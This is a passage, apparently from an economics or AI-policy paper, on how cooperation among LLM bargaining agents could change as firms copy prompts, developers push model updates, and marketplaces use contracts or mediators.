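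The simulations may describe changes in users' instructions better than changes in which models they use, because changing a prompt is much easier than changing a supplier. If a firm learns that a competitor gained by telling its agent to bargain harder, it can give its own agent the same instruction within minutes. Exploitative instructions could then spread even if every firm kept its current model.

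A Moran process replaces one agent at a time, but a developer can update every copy of a model at once. In the lending example, with a continuation probability of 0.5, tit-for-tat takes over from defection only if it starts with more than a third of the population. An update to a model with 40% of the market could move tit-for-tat's share above or below that threshold in a day.

Developers could also build a preference for collective welfare into their models, as *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* proposes. This would benefit society but reduce what individual users earn, so a developer that did it alone might lose customers. Marketplaces can also offer mediators or enforceable contracts, which make cooperation profitable without any change to the models.

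The biggest difference between the simulations and real development is that real developers can train a new model against the agents already in use. Cooperation that relies on repeated interaction would survive this only if the existing agents retaliate reliably enough. Under a contract like the one between the lending agents, lending is the best response to any strategy, so a newcomer could gain an advantage only by negotiating better terms or getting around enforcement.
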